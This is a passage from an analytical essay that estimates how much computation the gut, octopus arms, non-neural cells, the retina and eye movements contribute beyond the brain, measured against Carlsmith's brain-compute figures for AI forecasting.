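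Assuming ten times the firing rate and ten times the connections, for the gut and ganglia as well, brings the share to about 40%. Training compute would then rise by about 80%. This is a large change for a part of the body that a forecaster had ignored, but it is small compared with Carlsmith's range for the brain, which covers a factor of ten thousand. It also requires several unlikely assumptions to hold at once, including that an AI would have to replace everything these neurons do.

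### Animals with most of their neurons elsewhere

The gut has only 0.2% as many neurons as the brain in humans, whose brains are unusually large, but the share is higher in some other animals. Michel and colleagues found 2.6 million neurons in the gut of a mouse and 14.6 million in that of a guinea pig. A mouse's brain has about 71 million neurons and a guinea pig's about 240 million, so the gut has about 4% as many neurons as the brain in mice and 6% in guinea pigs.

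The common octopus has a much larger share of its neurons outside the brain. The zoologist J. Z. Young estimated in the 1960s that it has about 500 million neurons. Around 350 million are in its eight arms, and most of the rest are in two large vision-processing lobes behind the eyes. The central brain has only about 45 million.

An octopus arm has no joints, can bend anywhere, and has a long series of suckers that touch and taste. Much of its movement is controlled within the arm itself. In 2001, Sumbre and colleagues reported cutting the connection between an octopus's arm and its brain and then electrically stimulating the arm's nerve cord. The arm extended with a bend that travelled from base to tip, much as it does when an intact octopus reaches. The brain may only have to start the movement and set its direction, while circuits in the arm determine which muscles contract and when.

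An estimate of an octopus's computation based only on its central brain and visual lobes would therefore miss more than two thirds of its neurons. Including the missing neurons would roughly triple the estimate, or multiply it by about eleven if it had covered only the central brain. An equally large omission in humans would seriously affect a forecast, but human anatomy rules it out unless cells other than neurons do a great deal of the computation.

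### Do ordinary cells compute?

Most cells maintain a voltage across their outer membrane, and many pass electric current to their neighbours through small channels called gap junctions. The biologist Michael Levin argues that tissues use these voltages to store and process information about the shape a body should have.

Levin's best-known evidence comes from planarians, flatworms that can regrow a whole body from a fragment. In work published in 2010, he and his colleagues cut up worms and soaked the pieces for a few days in a chemical that blocks gap junctions. Some pieces grew a head at each end. When the researchers later cut these worms in plain water, the pieces again grew two heads, although nobody had altered their genes. Levin interprets this as a memory held in the tissue's electrical state.

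The experiment measured where heads grew, and a head takes a week or more to grow. Recognising a face takes a fraction of a second, and even a difficult mathematics problem usually takes only hours. Signals that guide growth could help build a brain, but it is hard to see how they could take part in each of its thoughts.

Hatton and colleagues estimate that a man has about 7 trillion cells with nuclei, around half of them white blood cells. If each performed one useful operation a minute, which is a generous assumption, together they would perform about 1e11 a second, a ten-thousandth of Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain. Each cell would need to perform about 140 operations a second to match that estimate.

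Critics mainly object to calling such processes memory or intelligence. The philosopher Fred Adams, who also opposes the extended mind, has argued against similar claims about bacteria and plants because a system can process information without thinking. Levin's supporters reply that brains evolved from these older electrical systems, so a sharp line between the two would be arbitrary. Neither view of the flatworms would change a forecast, because growing a head takes them a week either way.

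The physicist Philip Kurian considers much faster processes. His *Computational capacity of life in relation to the universe* (2025) gives an estimated upper limit on the computation that life could have performed over the Earth's history. The estimate relies on superradiance, an effect in which many molecules emit light together, and so faster than they would separately. In 2024, Kurian and colleagues shone ultraviolet light on microtubules, the protein tubes that help cells keep their shape. The assembled tubes gave back a larger share of the light than their separate building blocks did, which the team took as a sign of superradiance.

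That experiment measured light. Kurian gets from light to computation by treating the fast changes of state as operations and applying a theorem about how quickly a physical system with a given energy can change from one distinct state to another. This gives an upper limit on what matter could compute, much as the limit method does for the brain. It doesn't show that cells come close to that limit, or that they use the light to decide anything.

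Physicists have long doubted that quantum effects in microtubules contribute to thought. Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that the quantum states proposed in an earlier theory would break down in about 1e-13 seconds, while neurons take around a thousandth of a second to fire. Kurian's effect is also very fast, so Tegmark's calculation doesn't rule it out. But to affect a task, the flashes would have to change when neurons fire or muscles move, and no experiment has shown that they do. If one did, forecasters would have to revise their figure for the brain too, since neurons are full of microtubules.

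## Estimating the computation done in the retina

Estimates of the computation done in one human retina run from about 1e9 to 1e14 FLOP/s, or from a millionth to a tenth of Carlsmith's central estimate for the whole brain. They differ mostly because people modeled different things and updated their models at different rates.

### From light to nerve signals

Photoreceptors at the back of the eye turn light into electrical signals. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Stephen Baccus, January 22, 2020* (2020), Baccus, a neurobiologist at Stanford, says there are about 95 million rods, which work in dim light, and 5 million cones, which work in bright light. Photoreceptors pass their signals to bipolar cells, which pass signals on to retinal ganglion cells, whose axons form the optic nerve. Horizontal cells link photoreceptors and bipolar cells sideways, and amacrine cells do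 the same for bipolar and ganglion cells, mostly by inhibiting them.

Meister (2025), in *The Standard Model of the Retina*, reduces this circuit to a short calculation. Each bipolar cell takes a weighted sum of the recent light on a small patch of the retina. Each ganglion cell then adds up the outputs of many bipolar cells, typically ignoring the negative ones:

**ganglion cell signal = Σ weight × max(0, bipolar cell signal)**

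Amacrine cells can contribute similar terms, usually negative. Meister counts about 40 types of ganglion cell, each with its own set of weights.

A bipolar cell's weights typically have one sign in the centre of its patch and the opposite sign around it. Neuroscientists call this centre-surround antagonism, and it makes the cell respond to contrast. Suppose the central pixel has a weight of 1 and each of its eight neighbours has a weight of −1/8. Under even light of brightness 8, the sum is 8 − 8 = 0. If a shadow covers the three neighbours on one side and their brightness falls to 0, the sum is 8 − 5 = 3, so the shadow's edge produces a signal. Each sum takes nine multiplications and eight additions.

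Ignoring negative signals, which engineers call rectification, makes other calculations possible. When a fine pattern shifts, one bipolar cell's signal might rise by 3 while its neighbour's falls by 3. These changes add up to 0, but with rectification they add up to 3, so the ganglion cell fires whenever the pattern moves. In some circuits, amacrine cells also carry a motion signal from the surrounding area that cancels matching movement, so the ganglion cell fires only when an object moves differently from its background. Other ganglion cells respond to movement in one direction, largely because amacrine cells inhibit them from one side.

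Gollisch and Meister (2010), in *Eye Smarter than Scientists Believed*, argued that circuits like these make the retina much more than the image-sharpening filter most textbooks described. Such a filter would hardly need the fifty or more cell types anatomists had found. Three of their examples involve time and changing light.

The first is motion anticipation. Cones take several tens of milliseconds to reach their peak response, and in that time a well-served tennis ball travels about two metres. Yet in recordings, the activity in the ganglion cells keeps level with the image of a moving object or runs along its leading edge, instead of trailing behind it. Each ganglion cell collects light from an area wide enough that the object excites it early. A gain control then reduces the cell's response as the object passes, so most of the firing comes from cells near the object's leading edge. Anticipation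 works only over a certain range of speeds, and it fails for faint objects. If the object turns sharply, the activity continues in the original direction for a few tens of milliseconds before catching up.

Some ganglion cells also respond when an expected stimulus is missing. If a light flashes at regular intervals and then skips a flash, these cells fire at about the moment it was due. Two competing models explain this, and neither involves much arithmetic. One uses an oscillator that locks onto the rhythm and keeps going when the flashes stop. The other needs only the combined input of bipolar cells that respond to brightening and bipolar cells that respond to dimming.

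Light adaptation helps the retina cope with light levels that differ by about nine orders of magnitude between daylight and darkness, even though a spiking neuron can signal over only about two. Over a wide range, the retina's sensitivity falls in inverse proportion to the average light. Suppose a sheet of paper sends 80 units of light to the eye in a room where the average is 100, and 8,000 units outdoors where the average is 10,000. Dividing by the average gives 0.8 both times, so the paper looks equally white. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Markus Meister, September 24, 2019* (2019), Meister estimates that a model with three changing variables gets light adaptation about 80% right. He expects the ordinary flow of signals from photoreceptors to ganglion cells to account for most of the computation.

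### What the optic nerve carries

About 100 million photoreceptors feed about a million optic nerve fibres. The traditional explanation for this bottleneck is that the retina removes redundancy. Neighbouring points in a scene usually have similar brightness, so sending the differences between them takes less capacity than sending every value. Meister points out that this theory requires only two types of ganglion cell, one for brightening and one for dimming. He thinks it may be more useful to treat the retina as discarding information that the animal will never use.

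Live Science reported that researchers including the physicist Vijay Balasubramanian calculated that the 100,000 ganglion cells in a guinea pig's retina send about 875,000 bits per second, or just under 9 bits per second per cell. A human retina has about ten times as many ganglion cells, so it would send roughly 10 million bits per second if each cell sent as much as a guinea pig's. Meister estimates the capacity of the human cones at about 1 billion bits per second, so the retina would reduce the flow of information about a hundredfold.

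A bit rate is weak evidence about FLOP/s. Averaging the signals from every hundred photoreceptors would also shrink the data a hundredfold, but it would take only about a hundred additions per output and would lose most of the detail in the image. The ratio of inputs to outputs also varies across the retina. There is little or no pooling of photoreceptors in the centre of the fovea, the small patch used for reading and seeing fine detail. Gollisch and Meister conclude that the circuits they describe cannot work there in the same way. The fovea may therefore do less of this processing than the rest of the retina.

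### Moravec's estimate

In *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, Moravec (1998) estimated the retina's computation by comparing it with robot vision. He treated each ganglion cell as detecting an edge or a movement in its own patch of the image. Robot vision programs of the time took about 100 computer instructions to detect either. He judged that the retina processes about ten images a second.

**1e6 ganglion cells × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 1e9 instructions per second**

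An instruction is not quite the same as a FLOP, but the difference is small compared with the other uncertainties. One hundred instructions is more than detecting a single edge needs, since the nine-pixel example above took 17 operations. But the 100 also has to cover detecting movement, and Moravec left out motion anticipation, adaptation and the other functions that Gollisch and Meister describe. Ten images a second may also be too few. Carlsmith notes Moravec's remark that people can detect flicker at up to about 50 flashes a second. Using 50 would raise the estimate to 5e9.

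The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar reached a similar figure in 2010 by counting synapses. Carlsmith reports that Sarpeshkar counted at least one FLOP, twelve times a second, for each of about a billion synapses in the retina, which comes to about 1e10 FLOP/s.

### Neural-network models of the retina

Carlsmith compared Moravec's figure with estimates based on two neural networks that researchers had trained to predict the firing of real ganglion cells. Those estimates were four and five orders of magnitude higher.

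Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) used a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in an image. They trained it on recordings of salamander ganglion cells responding to natural scenes. Its predictions had a correlation of more than 0.7 with the real responses. The retina's responses to repeated showings of the same scene had a correlation of 0.8 with each other, so no model could do much better.

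Batty and colleagues (2017) modeled primate retinal cells, which are probably a better guide to human ones. They used a recurrent network, which carries some of its internal state from one moment to the next. The network captured about 80% of the explainable variance, the part of a cell's response that repeats when the stimulus is repeated.

Baccus, who worked on the salamander model, gave Open Philanthropy a breakdown of its cost. The network takes in 50 × 50 pixels over 40 time steps of 10 milliseconds each. Its first layer has eight filters, each covering 15 × 15 pixels and all 40 time steps, and it applies each filter at 36 × 36 positions. Counting a multiplication and an addition for each input, plus one operation for the threshold, gives:

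**(40 × 15 × 15 × 2 + 1) × 36 × 36 × 8 ≈ 1.87e8 FLOP**

The other two layers bring the total to 1.97e8 FLOP. The network repeats the whole calculation 100 times a second, so predicting one ganglion cell takes about 2e10 FLOP/s.

The estimate for a million ganglion cells depends on how many of them share a network. Cells can share the first two layers, so each additional cell needs only its own final step. Baccus calculated that predicting 2,500 cells at once would take 2.24e10 FLOP/s, hardly more than predicting one, or about 9e6 FLOP/s per cell. Carlsmith rounded this to 1e7 and got 1e13 FLOP/s for the whole retina. If every cell needed a separate network, the total would be 2e16, twenty times his central estimate for the brain. With ten cells per network, about as many as a typical experiment covers, it would be 2e15. Carlsmith says he is unsure how many cells per network to assume.

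He had less evidence for his estimate from the recurrent network. The network takes about 1e5 FLOP to process each 0.83-millisecond step, and he assumed one network per ganglion cell. This gives about 1e8 FLOP/s per cell and 1e14 FLOP/s for the retina. If several cells can share a network of that size, the retina estimate is too high.

| Model | FLOP per cell per update | Updates per second | Whole retina |
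|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec's edge and motion detectors | 100 | 10 | 1e9 |
| Salamander network, 2,500 cells sharing | About 90,000 | 100 | About 1e13 |
| Primate network, one per cell | About 110,000 | About 1,200 | About 1e14 |

The two networks use almost the same amount of computation per update, around a thousand times as much as Moravec's detectors. The rest of the gap arises because the salamander network updates 10 times as often as Moravec assumed, and the primate network about 120 times as often.

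Part of the thousandfold difference arises because the networks had a harder task. Moravec wanted to detect edges and movements, whereas the networks had to predict when particular cells would fire. But much of the difference may come from how the researchers built the networks, since neither team was looking for a model that predicted adequately with the least computation. At every update, the salamander network reprocesses the last 0.4 seconds of the film. If each first-layer filter could be split into a fixed spatial pattern and a separate time course, the network could apply the spatial pattern only to the newest frame, store the result, and combine it with those from the previous 39 frames. That would take about 530 FLOP per position instead of 18,000 and cut the network's total computation about twelvefold, though it might make the predictions worse.

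Carlsmith gives another reason for suspicion. The salamander network needs 2e10 FLOP/s to process 2,500 pixels, twice what the image classifier EfficientNet-B2 needs to label ten pictures a second, though each picture has sixty times as many input values.

The networks could also be too small. The researchers tested them on a narrow range of black-and-white images. Baccus's group had not checked whether its model reproduced the way cells fire together, which most of his colleagues think is important, and had barely tested it in dim light or with sudden changes in brightness. He still expected a fairly small network to be enough once researchers had the data to train it.

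### Newer models

Later work has improved the predictions but has not settled how many FLOP/s are needed. In *Biophysical neural adaptation mechanisms enable artificial neural networks to capture dynamic retinal computation*, Idrees, Manookin and colleagues (2024) addressed one of the gaps by adding adaptation to the network itself. Baccus had predicted that mechanisms borrowed from biology might allow simpler networks, so greater accuracy may not require more FLOP/s.

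The review *Retinal processing of natural scenes* (2025) describes deep neural networks as the most successful models of the retina so far. Two layers are often enough to predict responses to flashed photographs, but films of natural scenes seem to need at least three. *Modeling Retinal Ganglion Cells with Neural Differential Equations* (2025) models the salamander recordings with a network that describes continuous change, but still divides the data into 10-millisecond steps. *Filter-based models of suppression in retinal ganglion cells* (Shahidi, Rozenblit and colleagues, 2025) compares a simpler family of models across species and stimuli.

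*Higher-Order Convolution Improves Neural Predictivity in the Retina* (2025) uses a method that may require more computation. An ordinary filter multiplies each pixel by a weight, while a higher-order filter can also multiply pixels by one another. A patch of 15 × 15 pixels contains about 25,000 pairs, so a model that used all of them could need over a hundred times as much computation per filter, even though the retina's own computation would be unchanged.

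Meister's standard model gives a way to estimate the cost from the circuit. He treats almost every cell as a single point with one signal, and finds that this explains most of what neuroscientists want to explain, including much of the response to direction. Baccus likewise thinks that roughly one simple unit per cell would be enough, and counts about 10 million cells in the retina besides the photoreceptors. Suppose each unit combines 100 inputs and then filters the result over 40 time steps. With a multiplication and an addition for each, that takes 280 FLOP. At 100 updates a second:

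**1e7 units × 280 FLOP × 100 updates per second ≈ 3e11 FLOP/s**

The 100 inputs are a guess, though Gollisch and Meister say a ganglion cell typically receives excitation from 10 to 100 bipolar cell terminals. Adapting each photoreceptor to the light might take another 10 FLOP per update, which would add 1e11 FLOP/s for 100 million photoreceptors. The total of 4e11 FLOP/s is 400 times Moravec's estimate and a small fraction of the neural-network figures. Doubled for both eyes, it is 0.08% of Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain.

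### Using one yardstick for the retina and the brain

Dividing the compute of the most recent and detailed retina model by the standard brain estimate can be misleading. That model, the primate network, uses 1e14 FLOP/s, which is 10% of Carlsmith's 1e15 for the brain, or 20% for two eyes. Cotra's formula would turn that 20% into about 39% more training compute. With the bottom of Carlsmith's range, 1e13, the same division would imply that a single retina does ten times as much computation as the entire brain.

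This result comes from mixing two methods. The retina has roughly 100 million cells, so 1e14 FLOP/s is a million FLOP/s per cell. Carlsmith's central figure for the brain works out to 10,000 FLOP/s per neuron. The retina has about a thousandth as many cells as the brain, and it reaches 10% of the brain's total only because its estimate is a hundred times higher per cell.

A fair comparison applies the same measure to both. Carlsmith collected several ratios between the brain and one retina, partly from Moravec and Sarpeshkar.

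| Measure | Brain divided by retina | One retina as a share of the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 1,000 to 10,000 | 0.01% to 0.1% |
| Mass or volume | 4,000 to 100,000 | 0.001% to 0.025% |
| Energy use | 4,000 | 0.025% |
| Synapses | 100,000 to 1,000,000 | 0.0001% to 0.001% |

The synapse row may underestimate the retina's computation, because most retinal cells don't spike. Counting 1 FLOP per synapse 100 times a second for the retina's billion synapses gives 1e11 FLOP/s, about 0.01% of the central brain estimate. Using the estimate at the top of the table, two retinas would add 0.2% to the brain's run-time compute and about 0.4% to Cotra's training compute.

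The compute-intensive networks may give accurate estimates for the retina, in which case the brain estimate is too low. Scaling the two networks up by the ratios in the table gives 1e16 to 1e20 FLOP/s for the brain, which Carlsmith treats as weak evidence for figures above his mechanistic range. A forecaster who accepts the networks' estimates should raise the figure for the whole brain by up to five orders of magnitude, and the retina's share would still be a tenth of a percent or less.

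The retina's share could reach 10% only if retinal tissue did far more computation than brain tissue of the same size. Moravec suggested that vision matters so much to survival that evolution may have packed more computation into the retina than into an average piece of brain. Other differences suggest that the retina does less computation for its size. Baccus notes that a neuron in the cortex can have tens of thousands of inputs, and that signals there loop back and forth between regions, but signals in the retina mostly flow one way. The retina also seems to learn less. Meister told Open Philanthropy that people had looked for more sophisticated kinds of learning there, such as storing images, and had not found them.

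### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec estimated the whole brain's computation from the retina's. He took the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he multiplied the retina's 1e9 instructions per second by 100,000 and got 1e14. Adding another 1e9 for the eye would raise the total by only 0.001%.

The multiplier of 100,000 was controversial. Moravec had earlier estimated that the brain performs 1e13 operations per second. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* he explains that he later switched from neuron count to volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and his estimate rose to 1e14.

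Anders Sandberg objected in 1998 that volumes are not comparable when the tissues differ in structure and constraints. For example, the retina has to be thin and fit inside the eye. He preferred to count neurons. He also warned that the retina is highly optimised and repeats much the same circuit throughout, which could bias any estimate scaled up from it.

Moravec replied that the number of neurons is a poor guide to computation. He thought volume better reflected how much processing a piece of tissue does, because evolution could use the same energy and materials for two small neurons or one large one. The retina's cells are small because they have to fit in a tight space. He also argued that if the retina were highly optimised, it would do more computation per unit of tissue than the brain, so scaling up from it would overestimate the brain's computation.

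Both arguments have merit, but neither addresses a practical problem with scaling by volume, which is that measurements of the retina differ. Moravec described the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. Sarpeshkar gives it an area of 25 square centimetres and a volume of 0.4 cubic centimetres. With Sarpeshkar's measurements, the brain is only about 4,000 times as large as the retina, and Moravec's method gives 4e12 for the brain instead of 1e14. Scaling by neuron count, with 100 billion neurons in the brain and 100 million in the retina, gives 1e12. The choice of method and measurements could therefore change an estimate for the brain a hundredfold, but the retina's computation would stay between 0.001% and 0.1% of the brain's.

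Meister is sympathetic to scaling up from the retina to put an upper limit on the difficulty of simulating a brain. He does not think the retina is especially simple compared with other circuits. But he expects human-level AI to use methods better suited to silicon, and so to need less computation than the scaled-up estimate suggests.

### What a camera already supplies

The computation needed to replace a retina depends on what will use its output. An implant for a blind person has to send signals that a human brain can interpret. By 2019, after thirty years of work on retinal implants, people who had them were still functionally blind in tests and could tell letters apart only if each one filled their whole field of view.

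Meister blames the connection to the nerve fibres rather than a lack of computation. Each electrode stimulates many fibres at once, and the designers don't know in advance which types of ganglion cell it will reach. He says people in the field generally agree that a computer could produce suitable signals if engineers could connect it to the fibres one by one. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor E.J. Chichilnisky, January 23, 2020* (2020), Chichilnisky, who is developing an artificial retina at Stanford, is more cautious. He says researchers cannot yet reproduce every spike in every condition, even though his lab has recorded from around 500,000 ganglion cells. Large neural networks also use too much power for a wearable or implanted device.

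An AI with a camera has neither problem, since developers can train the rest of the system on whatever the camera produces. Automatic exposure does much of the work of light adaptation. Subtracting the previous frame from the current one reveals movement, at a cost of one FLOP per pixel. Correcting for a delay is also cheap once a program has located an object and estimated its speed:

**current position = last seen position + speed × delay**

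For a ball moving at 30 metres a second and a delay of 0.05 seconds, the correction is 1.5 metres. Making this correction takes two FLOP per coordinate.

Some of the retina's abilities depend on its light sensors. Rods respond to single photons, and bipolar cells discard the weakest rod signals before adding up the rest, which removes more noise than signal. To work in the dark, a camera mostly needs a more sensitive detector or a longer exposure, because extra arithmetic can recover only what the detector has picked up.

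A vision model's first layer usually detects edges and textures. Suppose this layer has 32 filters, each covering 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, and applies them at every second pixel across and down a million-pixel image. Each filter takes about 54 FLOP at each of 250,000 positions, so the layer needs about 4e8 FLOP per image. At ten images a second, that is 4e9 FLOP/s, four times Moravec's estimate for the retina. At a hundred images a second, it is 4e10 FLOP/s, or 0.004% of Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain. The vision model's total FLOP count already includes this layer.

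## Estimating what eye movements contribute

People see fine detail only at the centre of their gaze, so they move their eyes to look at one thing after another. This saves the brain a great deal of processing. A brain-compute estimate already reflects the saving, since it describes a brain with moving eyes. But an AI that has to process everything in view in equal detail might need more computation than the estimate.

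### How the eyes move

The fovea has the retina's most tightly packed cones. Its innermost part, the foveola, covers less than 0.1% of the visual field, according to *Finely tuned eye movements enhance visual acuity* (Intoy and Rucci, 2020). The eyes make two or three saccades a second, fast jumps that each bring a new part of the scene onto the foveola.

Between saccades, the eyes keep drifting along an irregular path and occasionally make a tiny jump called a microsaccade. Researchers measure these fixational eye movements in arcminutes, or sixtieths of a degree. Letters on the 20/20 line of an eye chart are 5 arcminutes tall with strokes 1 arcminute thick, and neighbouring cones in the foveola are about half an arcminute apart.

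Several parts of the brain steer the eyes. The frontal eye fields, in the frontal lobes, help choose targets for deliberate looks. The superior colliculus, in the midbrain, contains a map of directions, and strong activity at one point on the map triggers a saccade in the corresponding direction. Circuits in the brainstem convert the target into a burst of spikes, and the cerebellum corrects movements that tend to land too near or too far. The motor neurons are also in the brainstem, so the six muscles around each eye only carry out the command. Even drift seems to start in the brain. Researchers had long been unsure whether it came from noisy eye muscles, but *Fixational drift is driven by diffusive dynamics in central neural circuitry* traces it to central circuits.

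Carlsmith's estimate already includes all of these neurons. Imitating how the eyes are steered also takes little computation. To aim a camera, a program subtracts the camera's current direction from the target's, once horizontally and once vertically, and passes the result to a motor controller. Deciding what to look at takes much more computation, because it depends on recognising what is there.

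### An eye that sees sharply everywhere

We can roughly estimate the saving by imagining an eye that sees as sharply everywhere as it does in the fovea. *Designing and testing scene enhancement algorithms for patients with retina degenerative disorders* gives the retina a width of 42 millimetres. A sheet that wide, curved around the inside of an eyeball about 24 millimetres wide, covers roughly 1,000 square millimetres. *High-Resolution Imaging of Cones and Retinal Arteries in Patients with Diabetes Mellitus* gives an average peak density of 199,000 cones per square millimetre.

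**1,000 mm² × 199,000 cones per mm² ≈ 2e8 cones**

A real human retina has about 4.6 million cones, so the imaginary one would have about 43 times as many. Peak cone density is hard to measure and differs between people. *In Vivo Cone Photoreceptor Topography of the Human Foveola* (Ameln, Witten and colleagues, 2025) found an average peak of about 175,000 cones per square millimetre in the eyes of 30 living people, which lowers the factor to 38. Zouache lists published averages from 49,600 to 238,000, which would give factors of 11 to 52.

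The number of ganglion cells would grow much more. Over most of the retina, many cones share a ganglion cell. But each cone in the foveola has two of its own, one for brightening and one for dimming (Witten, Lukyanova and Harmening, 2024, *Sub-cone visual resolution by active, adaptive sampling in the human foveola*). The imaginary retina would therefore need about 400 million ganglion cells, compared with about a million in a real one.

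A second calculation gives nearly the same ratio. A formula in *Temporal information loss in the macaque early visual system* gives 29,609 of these ganglion cells per square degree at the centre of human vision. Witten and her co-authors counted an average of 13,640 cones per square degree there, so there are about 2.2 ganglion cells for each cone.

An optic nerve with 400 times as many fibres of the same thickness would be 20 times as wide, which is wider than the eye. The brain would not need 400 times as much computation, because vision is only part of what it does and much of any sharp picture is blank wall or sky. Nobody's brain processes those 400 million signals, so the estimate of the brain's computation is not missing anything by excluding them.

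### How small movements reveal detail

Fixational movements look harmful at first, since a shaky camera takes blurred photographs. But retinal cells respond mostly to change, and movement creates change wherever brightness varies from place to place:

**change in light on a cell ≈ distance moved × how steeply brightness varies there**

Suppose brightness rises by 100 units across a letter's edge, over a distance of 2 arcminutes. A drift of half an arcminute changes the light on a cell there by 25 units. If the same rise were spread over a full degree, the change would be less than 1 unit. Drift therefore makes fine detail flicker more than broad shading, until the detail is so fine that the movement smears it.

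Intoy and Rucci used a computerised eye chart to test whether people rely on this. Seven people with good eyesight reported which way each of six letter Es pointed while a tracker followed their right eye. The chart stayed still in some blocks of trials, and in others a computer moved it with the eye so that the image stayed almost fixed on the retina.

The researchers set the contrast so that each person got about 75% right with a still chart. When they fixed the image on the retina, the share of correct answers fell by about 25%. They had to enlarge the letters by about 40% to restore the original score, which amounts to dropping from the 20/20 line to the 20/30 line. Raising the contrast barely helped. According to *Temporal modulation improves dynamic peripheral acuity*, similar earlier experiments also found that fixing the image mainly makes fine detail harder to see.

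People also adapted their movements to the chart. Their eyes drifted about 15% more slowly than when they stared at a dot, and their microsaccades were about half as large. The most common microsaccade length was 10 arcminutes, exactly the distance from one letter to the next.

Witten, Lukyanova and Harmening filmed individual cones in the eyes of 16 people while showing them a tiny E for half a second. They used adaptive optics, which cancels the blur from the eye's lens and cornea. A motionless eye would need a separate row of cones for each bar and gap of the E. On average, people could read letters 18% smaller than the limit this sets.

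The size of this effect depends on the conditions. With a longer infrared wavelength, acuity in people's dominant eyes exceeded the limit by only 7%, and acuity in their other eyes fell 2% short of it. Cone density also explained up to 45% of the differences in acuity between people. The eyes tended to drift so that the image moved towards the part of the retina with the most cones.

To benefit from the movement, the brain has to avoid mistaking it for blur. In *Fixational eye movements enhance the precision of visual information*, Wu, Brackbill and colleagues (2024) studied whether the retina's signals contain enough information to do this. They recorded hundreds of ganglion cells at a time in pieces of macaque retina. They showed each photograph for half a second and shifted it randomly about every 8 milliseconds to imitate drift. A program then reconstructed the photograph from the cells'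 spikes.

On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the reconstructions averaged 0.62 to 0.64 when the program assumed a motionless eye. They averaged 0.64 to 0.68 when it inferred the movement from the spikes, and supplying the true movement added less than 0.01. The reconstructions also improved as the movements got larger, over nearly the whole natural range. The brain could therefore use drift without tracking the eye's exact position, though the inference takes some computation. The recordings came from the peripheral retina, so they don't show that the fovea works the same way.

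Too much eye movement harms acuity. *A Neural Computation for Visual Acuity in the Presence of Eye Movements* treats movement as mostly a hindrance that the brain has to compensate for by computation, though it too predicts that a small amount is better than none. Nghiem, Witten and colleagues (2025), in *Fixational eye movements as active sensation for high visual acuity*, found a similar balance by combining a model of the retina with tests of 17 people. In the model, responses fade if the eye is still, but if it moves fast there is no time to average out random spikes. In the tests, people read the smallest letters better on trials in which their eyes drifted further. In the 2024 experiment, however, people with the best acuity tended to have eyes that drifted less. Both findings could be right if each person benefits from a little extra drift but steady eyes have some other advantage.

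Moshe Gur, a critic of the idea, raised two objections to these experiments. A typical pause between saccades gives the eye only about 200 milliseconds to drift, but experimenters usually test people for much longer. Many laboratory screens also flash each image instead of showing it continuously. Rucci and colleagues replied in *The visual system does not operate like a camera* that they had got the same results on a screen that doesn't flash. Gur still maintains in his response, *Seeing on the fly*, that nobody has shown that drift helps during normal looking.

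Rucci's group answers the concern about screens better than the one about timing. People in the eye-chart experiment took about 12 seconds to read six letters, and even Witten's half-second display was longer than a typical pause. There is good evidence that drift helps people study tiny things, but its value in an ordinary glance is uncertain.

Even the larger effect takes little computation to replace. A fixed camera could make up for a 40% loss of sharpness with 1.4 times as many pixels in each direction, or about twice as many in total. Doubling the pixels roughly doubles the computation a vision network needs. For EfficientNet-B2, the image classifier in Carlsmith's estimates, this adds 1e10 FLOP/s at ten pictures a second, or 0.001% of his central figure for the brain. A longer lens would also make up for the loss, with no extra computation.

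### Looking again instead of remembering

Eye movements can also take the place of memory. In the early 1990s the computer scientist Dana Ballard and his colleagues asked people to copy a pattern of coloured blocks on a computer screen. Pelz's *Visual Representations in a Natural Visuo-motor Task* describes a 1995 version with real blocks. People took blocks from a supply and copied a model made of eight blocks in four colours, building the copy beside the model as quickly as they could. A tracker on a headband recorded where they looked.

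People can memorise up to four such blocks with few errors, so two looks at the model might have been enough. Instead, the 14 people in Pelz's experiment averaged 1.51 looks per block, or about 12 for the whole pattern. Most often, they looked at the model, picked up a block, looked at the model again, and put the block down. Pelz thinks they used the first look to find out the block's colour and the second its position.

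In the computer version, moving a block took about 3 seconds when people looked at the model twice and 1.5 seconds when they worked from memory. They seemed willing to take longer to avoid having to remember.

Ballard's group tested how much people remembered by changing the colour of a block in the model while their eyes were moving towards it. If the person had not yet picked up a matching block, the next look at the model lasted only about 50 milliseconds longer than usual, even though the person had already looked at the model several times. If the person was holding a block of the old colour, that look lasted about 129 milliseconds longer. People seemed to store the colour only once they needed it, and most never noticed the change.

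People rely more on memory when looking becomes harder. When Ballard's group moved the model 70 degrees away from the copy, the average number of looks at the model fell from 1.3 per block to 1.0. *When Natural Behavior Engages Working Memory* reports that people studied the model for longer, and took in more at each look, when they had to move further to see it again. *Just-in-Time Encoding Into Visual Working Memory Is Contingent Upon Constant Availability* (Hoogerbrugge, Strauch and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar effect when people had to wait to see the model. *Regulating Memory Use* confirms that people in these tasks normally remember much less per look than they could.

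It is less clear how far the result extends beyond copying. In her reply, *Deictic codes, embodiment of cognition, and the real world* (1997), Julie Epelboim objected that such experiments neglect meaning, purpose and learning. The blocks were random, so participants had little reason to learn the pattern. Ballard's results partly support her, because participants looked at the model only 0.7 times per block when all the blocks were the same colour and people could recognise larger shapes.

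People save very little memory, by a computer's standards, when they look back at the model. One of four colours takes two bits to store and a position on an 8 × 8 grid takes six, which brings the whole pattern to 64 bits, or 8 bytes. An AI that couldn't look back at the model could store it using almost no memory.

Ballard's group also suggested that remembering fewer things makes a task easier to learn. Suppose a learner chooses at each step from *V* actions, each of which it can apply to any of *M* remembered items. The number of possible sequences of *s* steps is:

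**(M × V)^s**

In a seven-step task, doubling the number of remembered items multiplies the number of possible sequences by 2^7, or 128. This is close to a worst case, because it assumes the learner tries sequences blindly. Training a neural network usually avoids most of that search by adjusting the network a little at a time towards better results.

### The extra work that eye movements create

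Moving the eyes also creates work for the brain. *Rapid updating of spatial working memory across saccades* puts the top speed of saccades at about 750 degrees a second, fast enough to smear the image across the retina. People rarely notice the smear, partly because of saccadic suppression, a brief loss of visual sensitivity that begins just before the eyes move and ends soon after they stop. For example, people who look from one eye to the other in a mirror don't see their eyes move, although a person standing nearby can.

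This seems to be partly because the brain dampens vision when it sends the command to move. The sharp images before and after the saccade also mask the blur between them, and researchers disagree about how much each effect contributes. The sweep of the image may even be useful. *What one sees depends on how far the eye has moved* argues that saccades, like drift, turn patterns in space into changes over time, so the length of a saccade affects which details people see best. A robot that doesn't need this information can save computation by ignoring the frames its camera takes while turning.

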